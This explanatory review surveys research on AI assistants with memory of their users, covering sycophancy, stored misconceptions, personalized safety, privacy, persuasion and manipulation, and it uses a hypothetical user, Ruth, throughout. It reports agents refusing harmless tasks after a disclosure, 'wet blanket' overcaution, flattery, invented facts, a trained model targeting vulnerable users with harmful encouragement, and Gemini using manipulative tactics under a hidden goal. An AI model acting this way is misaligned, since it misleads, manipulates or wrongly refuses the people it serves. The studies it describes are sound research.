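The results most likely differ because of how the models received the personal details. Jain and colleagues supplied the profiles with an instruction to personalize, but Kelley and Riedl gave no instructions on how to use the persona. When Jain and colleagues supplied only the raw conversations, Claude became just 2 points more sycophantic and GPT 4.1 Mini 4 points, close to Kelley and Riedl's result.

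The wording of the requests may also have contributed. "Was I wrong?" encourages reassurance, and 75 words leave little room for both sympathy and criticism. Kelley and Riedl used a neutral summary of the conflict and asked whether the user was justified. The two studies also had no models in common, and GPT 5.1's steadiness shows how much models can differ. The scoring methods differed too, but this probably matters less, since a judge comparing two answers should notice if one leaves out the criticism.

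Kelley and Riedl found that models became more independent as advisers, but in their study users wanted help with a problem rather than a verdict on their behaviour. In the same reply, a model could question whether Ruth's real difficulty is her brother and excuse her for lying to him. Researchers could settle the matter by giving the same models a random persona and a real profile, each with and without an instruction to personalize.

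### What memory systems leave out

A memory system can also make a model repeat a mistake that it has already corrected. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recalling Too Well* with Mem0, MemOS and Zep, three commercial memory systems that developers can add to an assistant. The researchers work for Writer, which makes AI systems for businesses.

Bensal and colleagues started with questions in science, medicine and everyday morality, and used a model to generate a plausible misconception for each. Two models then simulated a conversation in which a user asserted the misconception and an assistant politely corrected it. The memory system processed the conversation and saved short notes. Finally, a model received the notes with the original question. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the answer that the misconception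 favoured.

On the moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched in 1.6% of cases when it could read the whole earlier conversation, and in 40.2% when it had only Mem0's notes. The widely quoted 25-fold increase comes from this result. It is the largest ratio in the study, partly because the starting rate was so low. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 6.1% to 41.0%, and Kimi K2.5's from 16.2% to 69.8%. The effect was much smaller on the science and medicine questions, where Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 3.0% to 6.8%.

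The cause seems to be what the systems save. Mem0 kept an average of only 1.3 notes (about 47 tokens) from each moral conversation, mainly from the user's side. A note might record the user's belief but not the assistant's explanation of why it was wrong. Writer's *How personalized context quietly degrades AI accuracy* (2026) describes the result as a user's claim that is stored as a fact and resurfaces with every related question.

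Several comparisons support this account. When the invented assistant firmly contradicted the user instead of agreeing, Mem0's rate on the moral questions barely changed (from 43.7% to 42.1%), as one would expect if it ignored the assistant's side of the conversation. Zep's rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, which suggests that it kept some of the corrections. When the user eventually accepted the correction, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%. When the user had been right all along, the notes often corrected models that had been wrong.

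Shortening a conversation doesn't have to cause the problem. Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with a prose summary of similar length that covered both speakers, and GPT-5.2's rate on the moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. Its score on a separate test of factual recall rose slightly. A warning that memories might contain misconceptions helped less, reducing the rate to 26.5%. The researchers don't recommend summaries as a finished solution, because theirs couldn't reconcile new information with old.

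Suppose Ruth wrote in February that relatives don't need written loan agreements, and the assistant explained why they do. If the system saved only "considers written agreements unnecessary within the family", the assistant might treat this as a preference in April and leave the agreement out of its advice. Ruth would have no reason to suspect that it had earlier advised the opposite.

This doesn't explain Jain and colleagues' results, though. Their memory profiles contained no claims about the ten conflicts, so the models had no saved mistake to repeat. A profile can preserve a particular error, but it can apparently also make a model more agreeable in general, and the two problems need different remedies.

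Models' answers don't reliably show when a memory has influenced them. In a second study, researchers at Writer gave eight models financial questions and invented user preferences that contradicted the correct answers. When the preferences came from a software lookup, as they would in a real memory system, accuracy usually fell less than when they were in the user's message. But the answers were also less likely to mention the conflict, so a user would have had little sign that anything was wrong.

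### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. On 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole" in which the community had blamed the writer, the models endorsed the writer's behaviour 51% of the time. The Decoder describes one case in which somebody had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

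The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set either to endorse what they had done or to disapprove of it.

After the live conversations, people whose chatbot had endorsed them rated themselves about one point (25%) higher than the other group on a seven-point scale of being "in the right". They were also about 10% less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts, where ratings of being in the right were 62% and 43% higher and willingness to repair was 28% and 21% lower. When writing to the other person, 50% of people who had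 received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not.

One possible reason is that the endorsing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. A friend who hears only Ruth's side of a quarrel may still ask what her brother would say.

These effects were similar whether the reply was warm or neutral and machine-like, and whether people believed an AI or a person had written it, although those who believed it came from an AI rated it lower. The effects were stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective. This is a particular concern with assistants, because participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "fair" or "honest".

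People also rated the sycophantic assistant's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with a similar question. This is consistent with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that public voters favour agreement most when someone is wrong about a personal or moral matter. A company that trained its assistant on such ratings would reward replies that made people less willing to apologise.

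However, the experiments compared endorsement only with disapproval, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from endorsement making people surer of themselves and how much from disapproval making them doubt. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral reply but found that people often took it as mild approval. In the live conversations, nobody could check who was at fault, so some of the endorsement may have been deserved. The researchers also measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, not what they later did.

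None of the chatbots in these experiments had a memory of the participants. The results therefore show the effect of a single flattering conversation, but not whether the same flattery would be more persuasive from an assistant that a person had confided in for months.

### Training a model to be warm

Tone made no difference to how people judged themselves in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but the content of each reply stayed the same when the tone changed. Training a model to sound warmer may also change the content. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

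The warmer models made more mistakes on tests of general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their error rate rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, a relative increase of about 60%. The paper's abstract reports a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average increases on the four tests ranged from 4.9 to 8.6.

The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when a question came with an expression of sadness, and it was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model answers that it is a sphere, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. Other emotions, such as anger and happiness, did not significantly widen the gap.

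To check whether any extra training would have done the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on a "cold" version of the same replies, which was direct and emotionally neutral. These models performed about as well as the originals or better. The warm models scored nearly as well as the originals on mathematics and multiple-choice knowledge tests, and refused harmful requests as often. A company could therefore run its standard tests on a warmer model and miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, instead of training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

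The reason may be the human writing that models learn from. People soften hard truths to protect a relationship, so kind language and avoiding contradiction often occur together, and training a model on one could also teach it the other. If so, examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, might teach a model to do the same. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it. Kelley and Riedl's results are somewhat encouraging, since their models became more validating on the advice questions and also challenged the user's framing more often.

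### More recent models

Many of the models in these studies are now old, and GPT 5.1's results show that a model can receive a memory profile without becoming more sycophantic. But a more recent paper, *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), still found that profiles and retrieved memories increased sycophancy across 13 models.

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported testing 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to elicit inappropriate agreement with a particular invented user. Placing that user's profile directly before the message raised such agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. This is far below the 45 points Jain and colleagues found for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it averages over many models and a much wider range of topics. Long analytical text with no personal content slightly reduced agreement,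 so context length didn't cause the increase.

Conversations with a different invented user also raised agreement, so some of the effect seems to come from the presence of a personal exchange, even when the details are about someone else. If so, a system that hid irrelevant facts about Ruth might still be more agreeable than one that had never had a personal conversation with her.

Companies can overcorrect when they try to reduce sycophancy. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. An assistant with that fault might tell Ruth not to lend her brother anything, even if she had worked out that she could afford to lose $5,000 and wanted to help him.

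## When personal information helps an answer and when it intrudes

Giving an assistant less personal context could make it less sycophantic, but some questions can't be answered safely or usefully without that context.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who asks a model how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The model suggested weighing yourself once or twice a week, measuring your waist every fortnight and eating slightly less than you burn. This is sound advice for most people, but weighing and cutting calories could trigger a relapse in a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia, whose profile the researchers had but the model did not. The model did advise people with a history of disordered eating to consult a professional, but only at the very end of its answer. An assistant that knew her history could leave out the numbers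 and encourage her to talk to her therapist about wanting to lose weight.

Career advice can change in the same way. Suppose a man asks whether to take a better-paid job in another city. Without personal context, an assistant would sensibly compare salaries, rents and prospects. If he has mentioned that his wife died two months ago, it might also ask who he would be leaving behind, and whether he could let his house for a year before deciding to sell it. But if he only wants his CV cut to one page, her death is irrelevant, and opening with condolences could be a painful interruption.

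### Measuring the benefit

Kempermann and colleagues had professionals in health and finance invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions without seeing these profiles. OpenAI's o3 model then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for a particular client. For highly vulnerable clients, the average rating fell from about 5 to about 3. For the least vulnerable, financial advice scored higher than for a generic user. When the researchers added five facts about a highly vulnerable client to the question, the models' answers scored almost 4. Nobody checked o3's ratings against those of human experts.

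Wu, Sun and colleagues, in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, tested six models on 14,000 scenarios, with and without a profile of the user. In one scenario, a user asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love. The profiles raised the average safety score from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5. But the score combines sensitivity to risk, empathy, and how well the reply fits the user's circumstances. A model can hardly fit its reply to circumstances it hasn't seen, so part of the gain comes from how the researchers defined safety. The same objection applies to *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), which reports gains on all five of its safety measures for eight models that handle images and text.

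The best evidence from real use comes from Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, including 15,555 conversations about health. In 5,657 of these, the user had already revealed something lasting about their health or circumstances in an earlier conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated how risky the answers were with and without that history. About one in four conversations that it rated low-risk without the history became high-risk with it. The share of high-risk conversations rose most for fitness advice, since exercise that is harmless to most people can injure someone who has recently had surgery.

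These ratings measure risk, not injuries, and a judge that has just read a list of someone's illnesses may be inclined to see danger. The ratings also don't show that ChatGPT would have answered better if it had known the history. In the high-risk cases that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had usually already told ChatGPT about the ulcer, the operation or the suicidal thoughts, sometimes in the same conversation. ChatGPT adapted its tone and content but added no warning. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) likewise reports that most models still didn't respond safely enough to particular users even when given their profiles.

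*The Severance Problem* (Litvak and Liu, 2026) compared the advice five models gave with and without notes about ten invented people. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rated every model's advice more useful and less often harmful with the notes. But the models also invented information in 3.7% to 11.7% of answers with the notes, compared with at most 1% without them, and they mentioned fewer of the relevant facts they were missing. Having a few facts about a person seems to have led the models to make up others.

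A checklist of what might be missing, such as the user's health, dependants and past attempts, reduced invention to 4% or less. One 67-year-old prostate cancer survivor wanted a letter telling his doctor that he was refusing vaccines. Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned the cancer and wrote the letter when it had only the notes, but first asked what his oncologist thought when it also had the checklist. On average, the checklist made the models' advice slightly less useful because they asked more questions before answering.

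The notes also made the models less sycophantic, which seems to contradict the studies of memory profiles. This is probably because Litvak and Liu defined sycophancy differently. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it supported the user's plan without raising critical missing information, and the notes gave the models more of that information to raise.

### Relevance and contextual integrity

A fact is relevant to an answer if a well-informed adviser acting for the person would use it to answer the question. The girl's anorexia is therefore relevant to her diet advice, but her religion, which was also in her profile, is not. Because the adviser acts for the person, facts that would only help to sway that person are not relevant. An adviser acting for Ruth, for example, would not bring up her father to get her to lend the money. An adviser can also use a fact without mentioning it, for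 example by leaving calorie targets out of the girl's meal plan.

Advisers don't always agree on which personal facts are relevant. Kempermann and colleagues asked ten professionals per topic to rank 14 facts about a client by their importance for safe advice. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), their agreement was 0.84 for managing debt but only 0.15 for substance use and other risky habits. Users may be fairly good judges of relevance. When members of the public ranked the same facts by how likely they would be to disclose them, an average of 4.5 of their top five facts for health topics were also in the professionals' top five.

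An assistant can also fail by not using a relevant fact. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of long-term mental health support, reports that the assistant's most common omissions after a user's crisis were not following up and not suggesting a recovery plan.

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different standard, contextual integrity. On this view, passing on information violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting where someone shared it. A patient expects her doctor to discuss her depression with a specialist but not with her employer, even though her employer might find it highly relevant.

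The two standards can conflict. Suppose Ruth has linked her inbox to the assistant, and a cousin emails her in confidence to say that Ruth's brother's firm has lost its biggest customer. The email is relevant to the loan, and reminding Ruth of it reveals nothing her cousin hasn't already told her. If she asks for help with a message to her brother, the news is still relevant, but including it would break the cousin's confidence. So an assistant has to consider both whether a fact would improve the answer and who will read it.

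People usually keep the parts of their lives separate by telling different things to different people. Someone who discusses their marriage and a work spreadsheet with the same assistant loses that separation, because both conversations can end up in one memory profile.

### Benchmarks of misused memory

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often stored memories distort answers. Each memory is assigned a domain, such as health or work, and so is the user's question. Cross-domain leakage occurs when a memory from a different domain than the question inappropriately influences the answer, although it is irrelevant to answering correctly. The man's bereavement could therefore shape advice about the job without counting as leakage, if it is relevant to that advice.

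Some questions call for a neutral, factual answer that does not depend on who is asking. Memory-induced sycophancy occurs when the model answers such a question by deferring to, reinforcing or aligning with the user's beliefs or attributes because it remembers them.

The benchmark has 200 questions that test for leakage, 200 that test for sycophancy, and 100 that require a memory. For leakage and sycophancy, a judge model scores each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counts as a failure. Models answer each question three times and fail it if any answer fails. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97.8% for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates, at 4% for leakage and 59% for sycophancy.

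These rates are much higher than one would expect in everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made other models fail. Giving each model three chances to fail on each question raises the rates further. A model with an independent 30% chance of failing each time would fail 66% of the questions (1 − 0.7³). But the memories caused much of the leakage, since replacing them with memories from other samples cut the failure rates by a factor of 2 to 12.

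In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 1,700 questions, without memory and with each of four memory systems. They looked for irrelevant personal references, sycophancy and repetition. A judge model scored the first two from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. Software scored repetition as 1 minus the average similarity between a model's answers to different questions, so a higher score means more variety.

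Memory reduced the combined scores by 26% to 61%. Some of that drop was inevitable, because a model without memories can't bring them up, so it scores almost perfectly on irrelevance. But sycophancy also increased. On questions containing a false claim, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 81% without memory to 44% with Mem0. The memory systems often fetched notes even when nothing stored was relevant. The models then gave the notes more than twice as much attention per token as they gave the question, which may explain some of the failures.

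Wang and colleagues' benchmark, PRISK, separates the effects of a profile from those of retrieved memories. The table below gives average scores for 13 models, calculated from the published results. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Risk | What the score measures | No personal context | Profile and memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant personalization | A judge model's rating of how well the answer avoids needless references to the user | 100 | 54 |
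| Narrowed preferences | The percentage of options useful to this user that the answer includes | 81 | 40 |
| Sycophantic bias | A judge model's rating of how well the answer resists drifting towards the user's preferences | 87 | 25 |

The profile caused most of the harm. When Wang and colleagues reversed a preference in it, 94.8% of the answers they tested switched sides. The judge rated sycophancy by comparing each answer with a generic one, so it may have counted some legitimate tailoring as sycophancy.

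Missing options are harder for a user to notice than an irrelevant remark, because the user never sees them. The models left out different useful options depending on the user's gender, age and physical health. Asking a model to consider first whether it needed the profile removed most of the irrelevant references, raising Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 16 to 91. But its answers still included only 39% of the useful options, up from 31%. An assistant could therefore stop mentioning Ruth's divorce but still limit the options it offers her because of it.

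### Unequal treatment after disclosure

Disclosing a diagnosis can affect the help a person gets with unrelated tasks. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) tests AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, with and without a statement that the user has a mental health condition. With the disclosure, models tended to refuse harmful tasks more often, which may protect some people, but several also refused harmless tasks more often. Someone who mentions depression and then asks an agent to book a train could be refused because of the disclosure, which an adviser acting for them would not accept as a reason.

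Participants in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) noticed that advice often became more cautious once a user disclosed autism. In one case the model discouraged the user from asking someone out. One participant described this kind of advice as "Hold back, blend in, conceal, don't feel", while another was glad not to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Two autistic people could reasonably want opposite advice, so an assistant would do better to ask what the person wants than to infer it from the diagnosis.

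*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) compares answers to 50 questions for users who disclosed an LGBTQIA+ identity, disclosed that they were straight, or disclosed neither. The answers mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity in 39 cases and a straight one in only 2, though identity may be relevant to some requests for emotional support. Two answers to LGBTQIA+ users were discriminatory and none in the other groups were, but two cases are too few to estimate a rate.

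Models can also express prejudice about people with a diagnosis. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025) reports that most of the models tested showed at least as much stigma towards people with alcohol dependence or schizophrenia as towards those with depression. GPT-4o, for example, indicated unwillingness to work closely with someone dependent on alcohol. The models were responding to descriptions of third parties, so the results don't show how they would treat a user with the same condition.

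PRISK comes closest to measuring how personal information affects the quality of answers to unrelated questions. Adding a personal profile lowered accuracy on mathematics, common-sense and general knowledge questions by up to 4.3%. But the profiles combined health with age, income and other attributes, so the effect of a diagnosis alone is unknown.

### What withholding context costs

Withholding personal context can protect users' independence by giving a model less to flatter them with, although personalized advice was more independent in one of Kelley and Riedl's tests. Withholding context can also make the advice worse. Pulipaka and colleagues measured this trade-off by giving the model only memories similar enough in meaning to the question. Their strictest filter cut average failure rates from 50% to 0% for leakage and from 88% to 14% for sycophancy, but failures rose from 20% to 97%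 on questions that required a memory.

When another model chose the memories, failures on those questions rose less, from 19% to 27%. Leakage fell to 31%, but sycophancy hardly changed. Keeping more facts available also reduces privacy. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that using a profile to make advice safer means reading and storing more health information, and they suggest profiles that expire or stay on the user's device.

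Similarity is also a poor substitute for relevance. If Ruth asks about lending her brother money, a note that her father thinks she is careless with money may look more similar to her question than a note that her housing is unsettled. A similarity filter could then hide her housing situation, which she most needs the assistant to consider, and keep her father's opinion, which is most likely to sway her.

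## Persuasion and manipulation

An assistant could mention Ruth's father in an honest answer about the loan. If she asks why the decision upsets her so much, his criticism of her since childhood may be part of the explanation. But an assistant could also mention him because doing so is likely to make her lend the money. That would be manipulation, which is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits its weaknesses instead of giving reasons.

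### Four ways to influence Ruth

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a 2026 Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, uses "persuasion" broadly, for any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Persuasion in this sense includes rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons for the person to weigh, and manipulation, which undermines that weighing. The study treats deception as the kind of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion is separate because it works by forcibly restricting a person's choices.

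Suppose someone has instructed the assistant to get Ruth to lend her brother the whole $60,000. The assistant could point out that he repaid the $5,000 he once borrowed, and that a written agreement would give her a legal claim if he stopped paying. Ruth can check both points and still decide that she needs the money for somewhere to live. This is rational persuasion, even though the assistant has taken a side.

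The assistant could instead write that lending the money would finally prove her father wrong. This would be manipulation, even though he might be impressed. His opinion of her has no bearing on whether a building firm can repay a loan, and the remark works mainly because she doubts herself.

The assistant could also deceive Ruth about the cousin's email, which is in her linked inbox and shows that the firm has lost its biggest customer. If she asks whether there is any sign of trouble and the assistant has found the email but replies that it has found nothing, it is lying. If it leaves the email out to keep her confident, it is deceiving her by omission. If it failed to find the email, Ruth would be just as badly informed, but nobody would have deceived her.

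An assistant would be coercing a user if, for example, it withheld her finished divorce papers until she transferred money. She might understand the situation perfectly and still pay. An assistant that only chats has little power to do this, but one that controls a user's files or accounts has more.

An appeal to emotion isn't necessarily manipulative. Reminding Ruth how afraid she was in January of having nowhere to live would frighten her again, but the loan does put her housing at risk.

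### Manipulation without intentions

The DeepMind definition requires a manipulator to act deliberately, and it is uncertain whether a language model can. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a system behaves as if it had goals from whether it has intentions. Philosophers' accounts of manipulation differ in how much they depend on whether the manipulator has intentions.

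If manipulation means influence that bypasses reason, as a subliminal image might, then a model could manipulate someone without intending anything, because only the effect on the target matters. But this definition doesn't easily fit the remark about Ruth's father. She might think about it for hours before concluding that the loan would prove him wrong, so the remark has hardly bypassed her reasoning. The definition is also too broad, since a friendly tone can influence people without their thinking about it, and few would call that manipulative.

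In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum described manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. This definition fits the remark better, because the remark plays on a self-doubt recorded in Ruth's memory profile. The philosopher Robert Noggle's idea that manipulation induces a "faulty mental state" helps explain what is wrong with the remark, which leads Ruth to give her father's opinion more weight than it deserves in a decision about a building firm.

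Training can lead a model to exploit people's weaknesses even if the model doesn't intend to. If people who doubt themselves give higher ratings to replies that play on their doubts, training on those ratings will make such replies more common.

The philosopher Michael Klenk argued in 2022 that manipulation is always careless but need not be hidden. On his account, manipulators choose whatever works, without caring whether it shows the other person good reasons. This is hard to apply to AI because a system that cares about nothing would be careless in everything it says, even when it correctly answers a question about bus times.

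In practice, researchers can get round this by changing the facts and seeing whether the advice changes. They could ask about Ruth's loan twice, once with a healthy firm and once with a failing one. An assistant that recommends lending both times is evidently not responding to the reasons. This test requires no theory of the model's mind, but passing it doesn't rule out manipulation. An assistant could recommend the loan only when the firm is healthy and still use Ruth's father to get her to agree.

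Even if Ruth's brother repaid everything and she ended up better off, Akbulut and colleagues would still count the way the assistant influenced her as a harm, separate from any harm in the outcome. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities only where this causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

### How much personal data adds to persuasion

Most experiments measure persuasion in the broad sense. They record how far people change their minds, whatever changed them.

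*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated social and political questions online for about ten minutes, each arguing an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

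The odds of moving towards the opponent's side were 81% higher against GPT-4 with the six facts than against a human without them. Human opponents did no better when they had the facts. The odds were 22% higher against GPT-4 without the facts than against humans, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The original paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal data than without it. In September 2026, an *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The estimated advantage from the data is 49%, with an uncertainty range of −3% to +128% (*p* = 0.07). The trial therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal data can out-argue people in this format, but not that the data improved its performance.

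A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that personal details make little difference to how persuasive a model is. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models, most of which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it in the participant's own words. Others also used nine facts such as age and party. On average, personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method of personalization added more than 1 point.

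Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Some of the facts were wrong, so this was less rational than it looks. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Ruth would have a hard time checking two dozen plausible claims about loans to small firms in one evening.

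Other results are mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both, appeals tailored to the wrong person did worse than generic ones, so an error in a memory profile could make an assistant less persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that in experiments on charitable giving, a chatbot's emotional style changed people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently change their donations.

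### Closer to real confidences

Two trials from 2026 come closer to Ruth's situation. In the first, Moore, Goodman and colleagues asked 106 people to name a real decision they faced, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one (*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*). GPT-5 then argued against whichever way each person was leaning. Their views shifted significantly more than those of a control group that discussed something unrelated.

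Judging by the published totals, this control group had only about nine people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The trial also didn't compare GPT-5 with a version that knew more or less about the person. It does suggest that people can be persuaded about their own decisions as well as about politics.

Moore and colleagues also tracked opinions after each message. Of 84 people in that analysis, 44 barely changed their views, while 40 shifted considerably early on and then moved partway back. An average can therefore hide a large effect on some people, which matters if an assistant can identify them.

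In the second trial, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, 992 people talked to a model about their relationships on five consecutive days. The model had summaries of the earlier conversations, a profile based on a long questionnaire, or, for the control group, no personal information. People with the personalized models clearly noticed the difference, but they felt no closer to the model than the control group did. They also accepted no more impossible suggestions than the control group in a final task about uses for a household object.

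Participants whose model had memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions (by 0.17 standard deviations). This exploratory result was one of many comparisons and could be due to chance. After the first day, both personalized groups were less inclined to take the model's advice than the control group. The memory group's model had no memories yet, so the difference probably came from the instruction to personalize rather than from any information the model had about them.

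These results should lower confidence that an assistant with a memory profile can talk people into anything. But the model was giving advice and had no particular outcome to promote, so the trial provides little evidence about a model that does.

### Why the trials don't settle the matter

Most of these experiments used demographic facts or a short statement of opinion. Four months of Ruth's late-night messages reveal far more about what would sway her than her age, gender and divorce do. The evidence is also limited. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalization.

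Confidences aren't necessarily more powerful. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had explained their opinions in their own words, which is more revealing than their age, and this still added less than a point. But those opinions were about a policy, not about anything they were ashamed of, and they spoke to a stranger for about nine minutes, without the trust that Ruth has built up over four months.

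A better trial would recruit people who had confided in an assistant for months and agreed to take part. The assistant would argue for something harmless, such as giving a small sum to one charity rather than another. Depending on the group, it would have access to the participant's own history, someone else's, or none. Comparing the first two groups would show how much more persuasive the assistant is when it can draw on what the participant has confided. Comparing long-term users with newcomers would suggest how much the relationship adds, though people who stay for months may differ in other ways.

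### Learning whom to manipulate

A model can learn to manipulate people without being instructed to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. Llama answered simulated users, and another model gave each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the user's behalf. The researchers then trained Llama to make well-rated answers more likely, and repeated the cycle.

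In therapy-like conversations, the simulated users were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. When all of them rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in, it learned to do so within a few rounds. The researchers then made most users reward sound advice and a minority reward encouragement. The users' background descriptions usually hinted at which group they belonged to, for example by implying that someone was gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

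The model learned to recognise this minority and encourage their harmful plans even when they were only 2% of users, while advising the others properly. It also did so when the descriptions didn't imply that anyone was gullible, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

A model trained on user ratings can gain by targeting vulnerable users even if they make up only 2% of the total. Suppose vulnerable users rate harmful encouragement +1 and sound advice −1, and everyone else does the reverse. A model that treats everyone alike does best by giving sound advice, which scores an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. A model that can tell the groups apart can score 1 with every user by giving harmful encouragement to the vulnerable users and sound advice to the rest. The gain is small, but the ratings don't penalize the targeting. Paid raters are harder to target in this way because the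 model usually has no information about who will rate its answer.

The original model and the one trained with 2% vulnerable users did not differ on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up to three-quarters of it. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings but backfired in one, where a booking assistant whose software had failed stopped claiming that it had booked the trip and instead learned to talk users out of travelling.

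When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning almost always justified harmful answers as good for the user. Sometimes it included plans to manipulate users for their own benefit. The researchers acknowledge that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so the apparent intention may not be real.

The experiment is two years old and used small models and simulated users, some of which the researchers had instructed to reward harm. It shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it has done so in a product.

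### What later tests found

A milder version of the problem soon appeared in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model conspicuously flattering. The company later said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and that this had probably weakened the model's protection against sycophancy. Nobody has shown that the updated model singled out vulnerable people.

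Google DeepMind's 2026 manipulation test is the largest by a developer on its own model. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro when it had a hidden goal, such as promoting a risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to it when it had the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive anyone. The rest read one-sided information cards.

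In the policy conversations, another model checked Gemini's replies for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear and false urgency. It detected at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only the hidden goal. A model pursuing a goal can therefore use manipulative tactics without being told to.

More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. Gemini changed more minds about policy than the cards did, both with and without the instruction to manipulate, and the two versions did not differ significantly. Both versions also got more people to stake bonus money on investments than the cards did. Gemini had the least influence on health choices, where the cards, written as reviews from other users, were unusually effective.

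People changed their minds less when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged other people. These are only correlations. For example, Gemini may have appealed to guilt mostly with people who were already resisting.

The test did not cover the situation that matters most for Ruth, in which an AI exploits months of personal disclosures. The researchers leave highly personalized manipulation of vulnerable people to future work. They also gave Gemini a hidden goal, which an ordinary assistant may not have, so the 8.8% figure does not estimate how often Gemini manipulates people in normal use.

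### Companions that cling

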